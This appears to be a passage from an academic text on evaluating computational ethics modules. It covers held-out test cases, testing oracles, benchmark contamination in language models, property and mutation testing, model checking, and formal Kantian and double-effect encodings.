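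Guarini trained the network to permit allowing someone to die in order to be free of an imposed burden, but to forbid killing for the same purpose. The training set had four cases of each kind and the test set had another 33 of each. The network classified all 66 test cases the same way as the training cases. If the test cases were independent, this would be compatible with an error rate of no more than about 4%. But all the cases combine phrases from one short list, and within each group of 33 the act and the burden stay the same. The result shows that the network can handle new combinations of familiar phrases, but not how it would handle a case that needs a new phrase, or whether it could find the relevant facts in an ordinary story.

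The person who trained the network also supplied the correct answers. Guarini based the imposed-burden cases on Thomson's argument about abortion, in which someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of their kidneys. Some readers have come to accept abortion after rape because disconnecting the violinist seems permissible. A trainer who agreed with them would probably have labelled killing permissible in the imposed-burden cases. The resulting network might score just as well on its own test set while giving the opposite verdict in 33 cases. Guarini used the network to study how people might recognize similarities between moral cases, and did not claim to have validated a theory.

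His design could test fidelity if a specialist labelled every case according to one theory. The test score would then measure how well the network had learned that specialist's reading of the theory. A builder who writes her formula by hand has an advantage, since she can take it from the philosopher's text instead of training it on verdicts. She can therefore hold out all the specialists' cases for testing.

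### Cases without an agreed answer

Nobody has written about a new case, so there may be no agreed answer to compare with the module's verdict. Dennis and colleagues list the lack of a unique correct answer among four challenges for any benchmark of ethical behaviour. The other three are defining which ability the benchmark measures, how people will use the output, and which morally relevant features and explanations should count.

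Specifying which ability the test measures removes part of the difficulty. Dennis and colleagues use the case of the diabetic who needs someone else's insulin as an example in which the right action is unclear. It is much clearer what act utilitarianism implies. If the diabetic will die without the insulin, its owner can easily replace it, and nothing else of importance is at stake, the diabetic should take it. A specialist can give that verdict even if she thinks that stealing is always wrong. The instructions should therefore ask what the theory implies and have the specialist cite the part of the theory that supports her answer. If her only reason is that the action seems terrible, she has probably given her own moral judgment instead.

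This is less helpful with Kant or double effect, because specialists also disagree about what these theories imply, which limits the score any module can achieve. Suppose three specialists judge 30 cases independently and are unanimous on 21 but split two to one on nine. A module that always sides with the majority agrees with 81 of the 90 verdicts, so no module can score above 90%.

Two modules could each score 80%, matching 72 verdicts, even if one got three of the unanimous cases wrong and the other got every unanimous case right but sided with the minority in all nine split cases. The first has made three serious mistakes, while the second may just be following a minority interpretation, so the builder should report unanimous and split cases separately. If she says in advance which interpretation her formula represents, she can also recruit specialists who know it well, whether or not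 they accept it.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should be able to express a range of acceptable outcomes. Allowing a range is fair to a module when specialists disagree, but a case on which every verdict is acceptable cannot reveal a mistake. Such cases should not be counted in the table of error rates. The specialists also have to set the range before the run; otherwise the builder could widen it to include whatever the module returned.

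Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose building an "oracle" for each theory to deal with the missing answers. An oracle, in software testing, is whatever decides if an output passes. Their deontological oracle gives each action a value and passes an action if its value is close enough to the best available action's. In their example, a self-driving car must not hit people (−2), block an ambulance (−1) or damage another car (−0.5). A car that blocks an ambulance to avoid scraping another vehicle fails, because it could have chosen an action worth 0.5 more. If giving way would mean hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance passes.

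The result depends on the size of the permitted difference. If it is 0.5 or more, the car that blocked the ambulance to avoid a scrape also passes. An oracle is itself a formalization of the theory, with free choices of its own, so agreement between a module and an oracle may show only that both were built on the same assumptions.

Akintunde and colleagues propose that experts or other stakeholders review a selection of results and mark the ones they disagree with. A learning program then adjusts the oracle, and the process repeats until the reviewers have no more objections. This suits the aim of helping different groups express their ethical concerns and test systems against them. But the reviewers' final agreement with the oracle results from the adjustments, so it does not show that the oracle is faithful to a theory. To show that, the builder would need to test the oracle on other cases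 that played no part in the process.

Their ideas for generating cases are easier to adopt. They recommend looking for varied scenarios in which principles conflict and covering every pair of conflicting actions. Specialists could use a similar grid for double effect, perhaps varying whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the victim consents, and whether the agent has a less harmful option.

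### Language models and famous dilemmas

The canonical cases are useless as held-out cases if a builder tests a language model meant to apply Kant's theory directly, or uses one to encode the cases, as a builder might do to save money. Books, articles and websites have discussed the trolley and the transplant for decades, usually with the answer each theory is supposed to give. The model's training data almost certainly included both the cases and these textbook answers. If the model labels the footbridge victim's death a means, it may have inferred this from the story or repeated what philosophers usually write.

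Researchers have run into the same problem with other well-known stories. Dennis and colleagues describe Morables, a benchmark that tests whether language models can choose the correct moral for each of 709 fables and short stories. Its creators acknowledge that many of the fables and their morals are probably in the models' training data, so a correct choice may reflect memory. When they altered the stories and the answer options, even strong models did badly, sometimes rejecting their own earlier answers.

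Replacing the trolley with a runaway train would not make the footbridge a new case, because a model could still match it to the original by its structure. The specialists should write new stories and keep both the stories and the verdicts off the internet until after the test. Existing collections cannot replace these new stories. For example, DailyDilemmas, another benchmark that Dennis and colleagues review, contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, but GPT-4 helped create them, they have no definitive answers, and later models may have trained on them.

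New stories can still give too favourable a result if they closely resemble what the model has learned. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, studied a program that classifies situations as moral or immoral. Its accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%, barely above chance, after small changes to the descriptions, some only three to five words long, that reversed the correct label. Wording that implied a particular label reduced accuracy to 77%. Fitzgerald concludes that many ethics models have substantially overfitted. Although the program was not encoding cases for a module, these results are a reason to have specialists include stories in which a small detail reverses the verdict, and to keep loaded words out of all the stories.

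A language model may also have its own moral leanings. Dennis and colleagues report that, on the Greatest Good Benchmark, many models strongly endorse helping everyone impartially but reject harming some people to benefit others. A model with that preference might describe a harm as intended because it rates the action as wrong, as a human encoder might. Its encodings could then make a double-effect module more likely to return "forbidden", even though nobody had shown the model the specialists' verdicts.

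The builder needs to keep a record of any model she uses, because companies update their models, sometimes without changing the name, and the same prompt can produce different answers even on the same day. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date, system prompt and sampling settings, and saving the outputs. Running the model several times on one story shows how stable its encoding is, but doesn't replace independent encoders, because every run may share the same bias. At least one person should therefore encode each case.

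## Testing how verdicts change and what reasons are given

Testing on held-out cases still requires specialists to say what the theory implies about each one, and they may disagree. A property test needs no verdict on any single case. The tester alters a case in one respect and checks that the module's verdict changes, or stays the same, as the theory requires. Act utilitarianism, for example, ignores motives, so a utilitarian module that permits an action must still permit it when the agent's motive is changed to spite. The tester can check this without deciding whether the action was permissible. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output nobody knows.

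### One test for each theory

HERA's encoding of the switch case is a convenient starting point for utilitarianism. Suppose the bystander hates the workman and throws the switch in order to kill him. Only the intentions change:

```
before:  intends throw_switch, not five_die
after:   intends throw_switch, one_dies
```

Throwing the switch still scores 4 and refraining still scores −4, so the utilitarian verdict must stay the same. HERA's module is certain to pass, because its utilitarian formula doesn't include intentions. But the double-effect verdict must change from permissible to forbidden, since the bystander now intends something bad and nothing good.

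People's identities should not matter to a utilitarian either. If the workman is the bystander's brother, and everyone's well-being is otherwise the same, the verdict must not change. Any error here would come from the person encoding the case, not from the formula. If she values the brother's life at 10 and each of the other five at 1, throwing the switch scores −10 + 5 = −5 and refraining scores 10 − 5 = 5, which reverses the verdict.

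The central test for double effect changes a harm from a side effect into a means. Suppose the side track leads back to the main line, so diverting the trolley would not by itself save the five, but the workman on the side track wears a heart monitor that cuts the power to the whole line if he dies.

```
before:  five_die := not throw_switch
after:   five_die := not one_dies
```

Each option has the same outcome as before, so the utilitarian verdict stays the same. The workman's death is now a but-for cause of the rescue, so the double-effect module must switch from "permissible" to "forbidden". The monitor makes the rescue depend on the death itself, which avoids the closeness problem. The two transplant encodings differ by a similar line but describe the same story, whereas here the story has changed in a way that matters to the doctrine. The test also has to start from a permitted action,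 because an action already forbidden on other grounds will stay forbidden.

Other clauses of the doctrine give further tests. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require an action's net goodness to exceed some positive amount, so adding a benefit and no harm should never turn a permission into a prohibition. Bonnemains and colleagues' OneForEach rule fails this test because it rejects the drone's mission once the drone's survival counts as an extra benefit.

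Kant's objection to the false promise is that the lender could not agree to it. An honest loan removes that objection, so the verdict should change from forbidden to permissible when the borrower will repay. In the style of Lindner and Bentzen, the honest loan looks like this:

```
has_money := borrow
repaid    := borrow
borrow affects the lender
repaid affects the lender (+)
goal of borrow: has_money
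```

The false promise case is identical except that it omits the two lines about repayment. In both versions the lender is a means, because borrowing affects him and brings about the goal, but he is not an end, because the only goal is for the borrower to have money. The module therefore forbids both and fails the test.

The module permits a loan if the encoder counts repayment as one of the borrower's goals, but people usually repay as a condition of borrowing, not because repayment is their aim. Unless the encoding rules count such payments as goals, the module also forbids taking a taxi home. The switch, footbridge and transplant cases would not reveal this problem because the victim gets nothing in any of them.

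### One event, two variables

No theory's verdict should depend on how many variables an encoder uses for a single event. If the workman's name is Smith, she could write his death twice:

```
one_dies   := throw_switch     value −1
smith_dies := one_dies         value 0
```

HERA's verdicts on the switch stay the same. But the stricter means condition printed in Dennis and Fisher's paper forbids throwing the switch, because a bad consequence now causes one that is not bad. The test lets us detect this error without deciding what is right in a trolley dilemma.

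The second variable, `smith_dies`, has to be worth 0, or Smith's death counts twice. With one person on each track, both options then score 0, and the utilitarian module permits either. If `smith_dies` is instead worth −1, and Smith's survival another +1, throwing the switch scores −2 + 1 = −1 and refraining scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the module forbids throwing it.

The test is uncontroversial only when the two variables clearly represent the same event. Combining the removal of the organs and the donor's death into one variable also changes the double-effect verdict, but this is a failure only if the removal and the death are one event. Whether they are is part of the closeness problem.

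A module that forbids everything would pass every test in which the verdict should not change. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar problem with rules for using people's financial data to monitor their mental health. An automated solver confirmed that the rules were consistent, but in the example it produced, nobody collected or used any data. The researchers therefore added scenarios that broke each rule, and the solver rejected them all. They also added a test that confirmed the rules allow data collection when every requirement is met. Property tests likewise need to include some cases in which the verdict has to change, and at least one in which the module has to permit something.

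### What model checking has established

Dennis and Fisher describe two classes of property for ethical reasoning systems. One is for showing that a program applies its ethical rules correctly, and the other is for checking, in particular scenarios, that the rules themselves are right.

Their example of correct application is a "governor", a program that compares ways for a robot to stop a person walking into danger. It ranks the possible tasks by Asimov's three laws, which require the robot to protect people, then obey orders, then protect itself. Under each law, a task may be better than, worse than or equal to another, so three tasks give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The researchers used a model checker to test the governor on every combination and established that it selected a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. They point out that this does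 not show whether the people affected would endorse the ranking.

Dennis's slides for a 2025 workshop, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, include one of the properties proved about the governor. If the robot chooses a task although another would be safer for the robot, the chosen task must either follow orders better or keep the human safer. On its own, this property would also hold for a governor that put orders ahead of human safety. A tester could rule that out by also requiring that the governor never choose a task when another would keep the human safer. The slides also report a proof that the governor eventually chooses a task, but only if the comparisons are transitive. If task A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, there is no best task.

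Dennis and Fisher's scenario tests are closer to ordinary test cases. An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its principles forbid harming people, animals, itself and property, and rank harm to people as the most serious. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked the aircraft's choice for every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that it uses the road only if there is no empty field. These tests depend on agreed answers, but hardly anyone would dispute the answers here. The attempt to verify that the smart home always evacuates in a fire is the same kind of test.

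Dennis's slides add other formal properties, such as whether a system avoids fanaticism under moral uncertainty. A system that is unsure which theory is right may weight each theory's values by the probability that the theory is right. Fanaticism occurs when an improbable theory determines the decision because it assigns enormous values. Suppose a system gives 99% probability to a theory that values a lie at +10 and 1% to one that values it at −10, with honesty worth 0 under both. The lie has an expected value of 9.8. If the second theory values the lie at −10,000 instead, the expected value falls to −90.1 and the system refuses to lie.

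This suggests another property test, multiplying all of one theory's values by 1,000. Doing so does not change that theory's own verdicts, and if the theories have no common unit of value, it should not change the combined verdict either.

Properties can also concern behaviour over time. *Formal Raising* describes work by Priya and Rao, who use a logic of obligation and time to verify whether a whole system is fair and explainable.

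### Singh's tests of a Kantian program

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) applied property tests to Kant's formula of universal law. She formalized the formula in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical proofs and can find some automatically. In her version, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and it is forbidden if the act would no longer achieve the goal once everyone adopted the maxim. She drew eight tests from Kant scholarship and moral intuition and ran them on her own formalization, on one based on the philosopher Moshe Kroy's work, and on the underlying logic of obligation without any Kantian rule.

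| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule adds something to the underlying logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A duty to do two things is the same as a duty to do each | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Acts that not everyone could perform are forbidden | Fail | Fail | Pass |
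| The rule evaluates maxims, not just acts | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The rule can forbid acts that rely on a convention, such as false promises | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The rule can forbid natural acts, such as killing | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Scores of eight, two and zero exaggerate the difference. The plain logic fails the first test by definition. The third and fourth tests also overlap, since Singh proves that any system that passes the fourth also passes the third. More importantly, she checked her formalization against the tests while writing it, so she was aiming for a perfect score rather than predicting one. But some of the results are general proofs. If obligations in her system can never contradict each other, that holds even for cases nobody has thought of, regardless of how she developed the system.

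Singh's work also uncovered a fault that no dilemma would have revealed. The formula becomes inconsistent when applied to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh excludes these maxims because they cannot guide action. The change is a repair because the reason for it does not depend on reaching a desired verdict in a moral case.

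Singh's discussion of lies and jokes works like a property test in which only the goal changes, since both involve knowingly saying something false. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, but a joke does not need to be believed. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Her system then forbids the lie and permits the joke, as the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues it should. Olson similarly compares a murderer and a surgeon, who both cut someone with a knife, and attributes the different verdicts to their purposes. But the surgeon's patient is also willing, so the comparison changes two things.

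Singh reports that her system fails another test, in which an irrelevant detail should not change the verdict. It forbids lying to get easy money, but permits the same lie if the maxim applies only to people called John Doe, because very few other people would then be lying. A name is obviously morally irrelevant, but Singh acknowledges that she has no general way to identify relevant circumstances. The choice of which circumstances to include can matter a great deal. Critics of Kant say that his test forbids a man to marry a man, since there would be no children if every man did so. Kantians reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man", which everyone could adopt.

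### Checking a whole argument

Singh's program builds on earlier work in which researchers checked a philosopher's reasoning as well as his conclusion. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) encoded Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth starts with someone who acts for a purpose and so regards that purpose as good. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose, so the agent must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has the right.

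Fuenmayor and Benzmüller reconstructed Gewirth's argument as logically valid after fixing some minor problems. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that automated theorem provers helped find and fix them. A valid argument may still have false premises, and this one has been controversial for decades. But a specialist can compare the encoding with Gewirth's text step by step, which checks fidelity more closely than comparing conclusions does.

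The researchers also tested the logic itself. With a program that searches for counterexamples, they confirmed that the logic does not imply that whatever happens ought to happen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* that it also handles versions of Chisholm's paradox. In the usual example, a man ought to visit his neighbours, and if he is going, he ought to tell them. If he is not going, he ought not to tell them he is, and he is not going. These statements seem compatible, but simple logics of obligation derive a contradiction from them. A module built on such a logic could fail on an ordinary broken promise, whatever ethical theory it represents.

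### Principles without intuitions about cases

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, reject intuitions about cases as a source of ethical principles and want principles that ethical theory justifies independently. They argue that facts about what people do or approve of cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Expert opinion does not solve the problem, since studies have found that professional ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. If this argument is right, matching the popular answer to the trolley problem does nothing to justify a principle.

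They derive a "test proposition" from each principle, a claim that must be true for an action to be ethical. Suppose someone steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. Under their generalization principle, the theft is ethical only if he could rationally believe that his reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons stole. He could not, because shops would improve their security and he would no longer get away with it. The proposition comes from the theory, and evidence about how shopkeepers would react shows that it is false.

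This procedure needs no intuition about theft, but someone still has to describe the action. Kim and colleagues say the description should contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, so the thief's reason refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch. In another example, an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey. If every ambulance driver did this, other motorists would ignore sirens, so the plan is unethical. Presumably, the plan would pass if limited to emergencies.

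Changing how one reason is described can reverse Kim and colleagues' verdict on a rescue. A pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus without noticing a car, and a bystander pulls him back. They require people to respect autonomy by not interfering with one another's ethical plans, and they describe the pedestrian's plan as crossing if no car is coming. A car is coming, so the plan does not apply and the bystander does not interfere with it. If his plan is instead to cross if he *sees* no car coming, the plan applies, and pulling him back violates his autonomy. Kim and colleagues could reply that he implicitly consents to being rescued, but that is a further judgement about the case. Their method removes intuitions from the choice of principle, but describing the plan still requires some judgement.

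### Testing the reasons

A module can also pass property tests for reasons unrelated to its theory. Singh's treatment of the "murderer at the door" shows how a system can reach Korsgaard's verdict without following her argument. Korsgaard argues that one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. He has to conceal his plans, so he assumes that the person at the door does not know what he intends, and he would therefore believe the lie even if everyone lied in such situations. Singh adds assumptions about what he would believe, and her system permits the lie. But she notes beneath the proof that her common-sense assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition and that the proof does not use them.

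A property test could confirm this. Korsgaard accepts that her argument does not cover lying to a murderer who openly announces his plans, and thinks one should refuse to answer him. If the system also permits lying to him, it is not relying on her argument.

Lindner and Möllney developed a way to extract reasons from HERA's formulas automatically. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. A necessary reason is a minimal claim that must be true for the module to reach that verdict. In their trolley case, where pulling the lever saves one person and kills a second, the do-no-harm principle forbids pulling it. The sufficient reason is that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason.

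The tester should write down the expected reason before running the module. In the transplant case, the doctrine of double effect should forbid the operation because the donor's death is bad and is a means to the rescue. Encoding B gives that reason. Encoding A also returns "forbidden" if the encoder adds a large loss of public trust, but only because the total harm outweighs the benefit. Encoding A would therefore pass a test that checks only verdicts but fail one that also checks reasons.

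Some actions are forbidden for several reasons. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be sufficient to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The tester should therefore ask for all the sufficient reasons and remove the ones that the theory does not recognize to see whether the verdict stays the same. A full list would also have helped with the smart home, where the encoding violated three conditions and Dennis and Fisher's explanation mentioned only one. The main obstacle is computing time. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining a double-effect verdict takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer even in their simple trolley case, and larger cases can take far longer.

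Reasons can also distinguish Kant's theory from a consequentialist imitation. The module that adds a penalty of −100 for using a person scores operating and refraining at −50 each with 51 patients, and requires the operation with 52. Kant's formula of humanity has no exception for large numbers, so a property test that increases the number of patients distinguishes the two. A module with an infinite penalty would pass that test. But it would still forbid the operation because operating produces the worse outcome, whereas a Kant module should forbid it because the surgeon treats the donor merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen's software lets a user check directly whether a person counts as a means or as an end.

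The tester also has to check where the reason came from. If the encoder enters "this act uses a person" or "pushing is bad", the module will repeat it as the reason for its verdict. That shows what the encoder thought, but it is no evidence that the formula can recognize such an act. The reason is better evidence if the module derives it from the causes and goals in the story.

Specialists may disagree about reasons too. Olson's program distinguishes maxims that defeat their own purpose when everyone adopts them from maxims that conflict with something every agent must will, such as staying alive. It puts murder in the first group, but Olson notes that the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman puts it in the second. A tester who expects one of these reasons should say whose interpretation she is using.

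### Choosing the properties

A builder can choose properties to suit her module, just as she can choose cases. She knows her formula, so she can easily list ten properties that it is bound to have. According to Dennis's slides, the field has no standard properties to hold her to.

However, fitting a module to a property is less harmful than fitting it to a case. A builder who adjusts an encoding until the module forbids pushing the man off the footbridge learns little about how it will judge the next case. But if she adjusts the formula until she can prove that it ignores intentions, it will ignore them in every case. Without a proof, she could fit the module to the few pairs of cases she tries, so other people should choose and encode the pairs after she has finalized the formula.

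Publishing the properties in advance prevents the builder from dropping those the module fails, or from deciding afterwards that the theory had required a surprising change all along. It also lets critics object or propose harder tests. But she can still publish easy properties, or write the formula only to satisfy the published list. Publication also does not settle disputes about the theory. For example, defenders of standard double effect and of triple effect expect different results when she changes the switch case into Loop. She should therefore cite the passage that supports each property and name the interpretation she is testing.

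She can find out how demanding her list is by running it on modules she has deliberately broken, a method software engineers call mutation testing. If she deletes the means condition from HERA's double-effect formula, the heart monitor test should detect the change. Deleting the condition that the agent must intend something good is harder to detect. The spiteful bystander case would not reveal it, because he also intends something bad, so the module would still forbid his action. She would need to add a bystander who throws the switch out of curiosity and intends neither good nor harm.

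Mutation testing cannot detect a condition missing from the original formula, such as the comparison with alternatives that HERA's double-effect module lacks. A builder would have reason to add an empty third track to the switch case if she took her properties from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the doctrine, but not if she took them from the module's formula.
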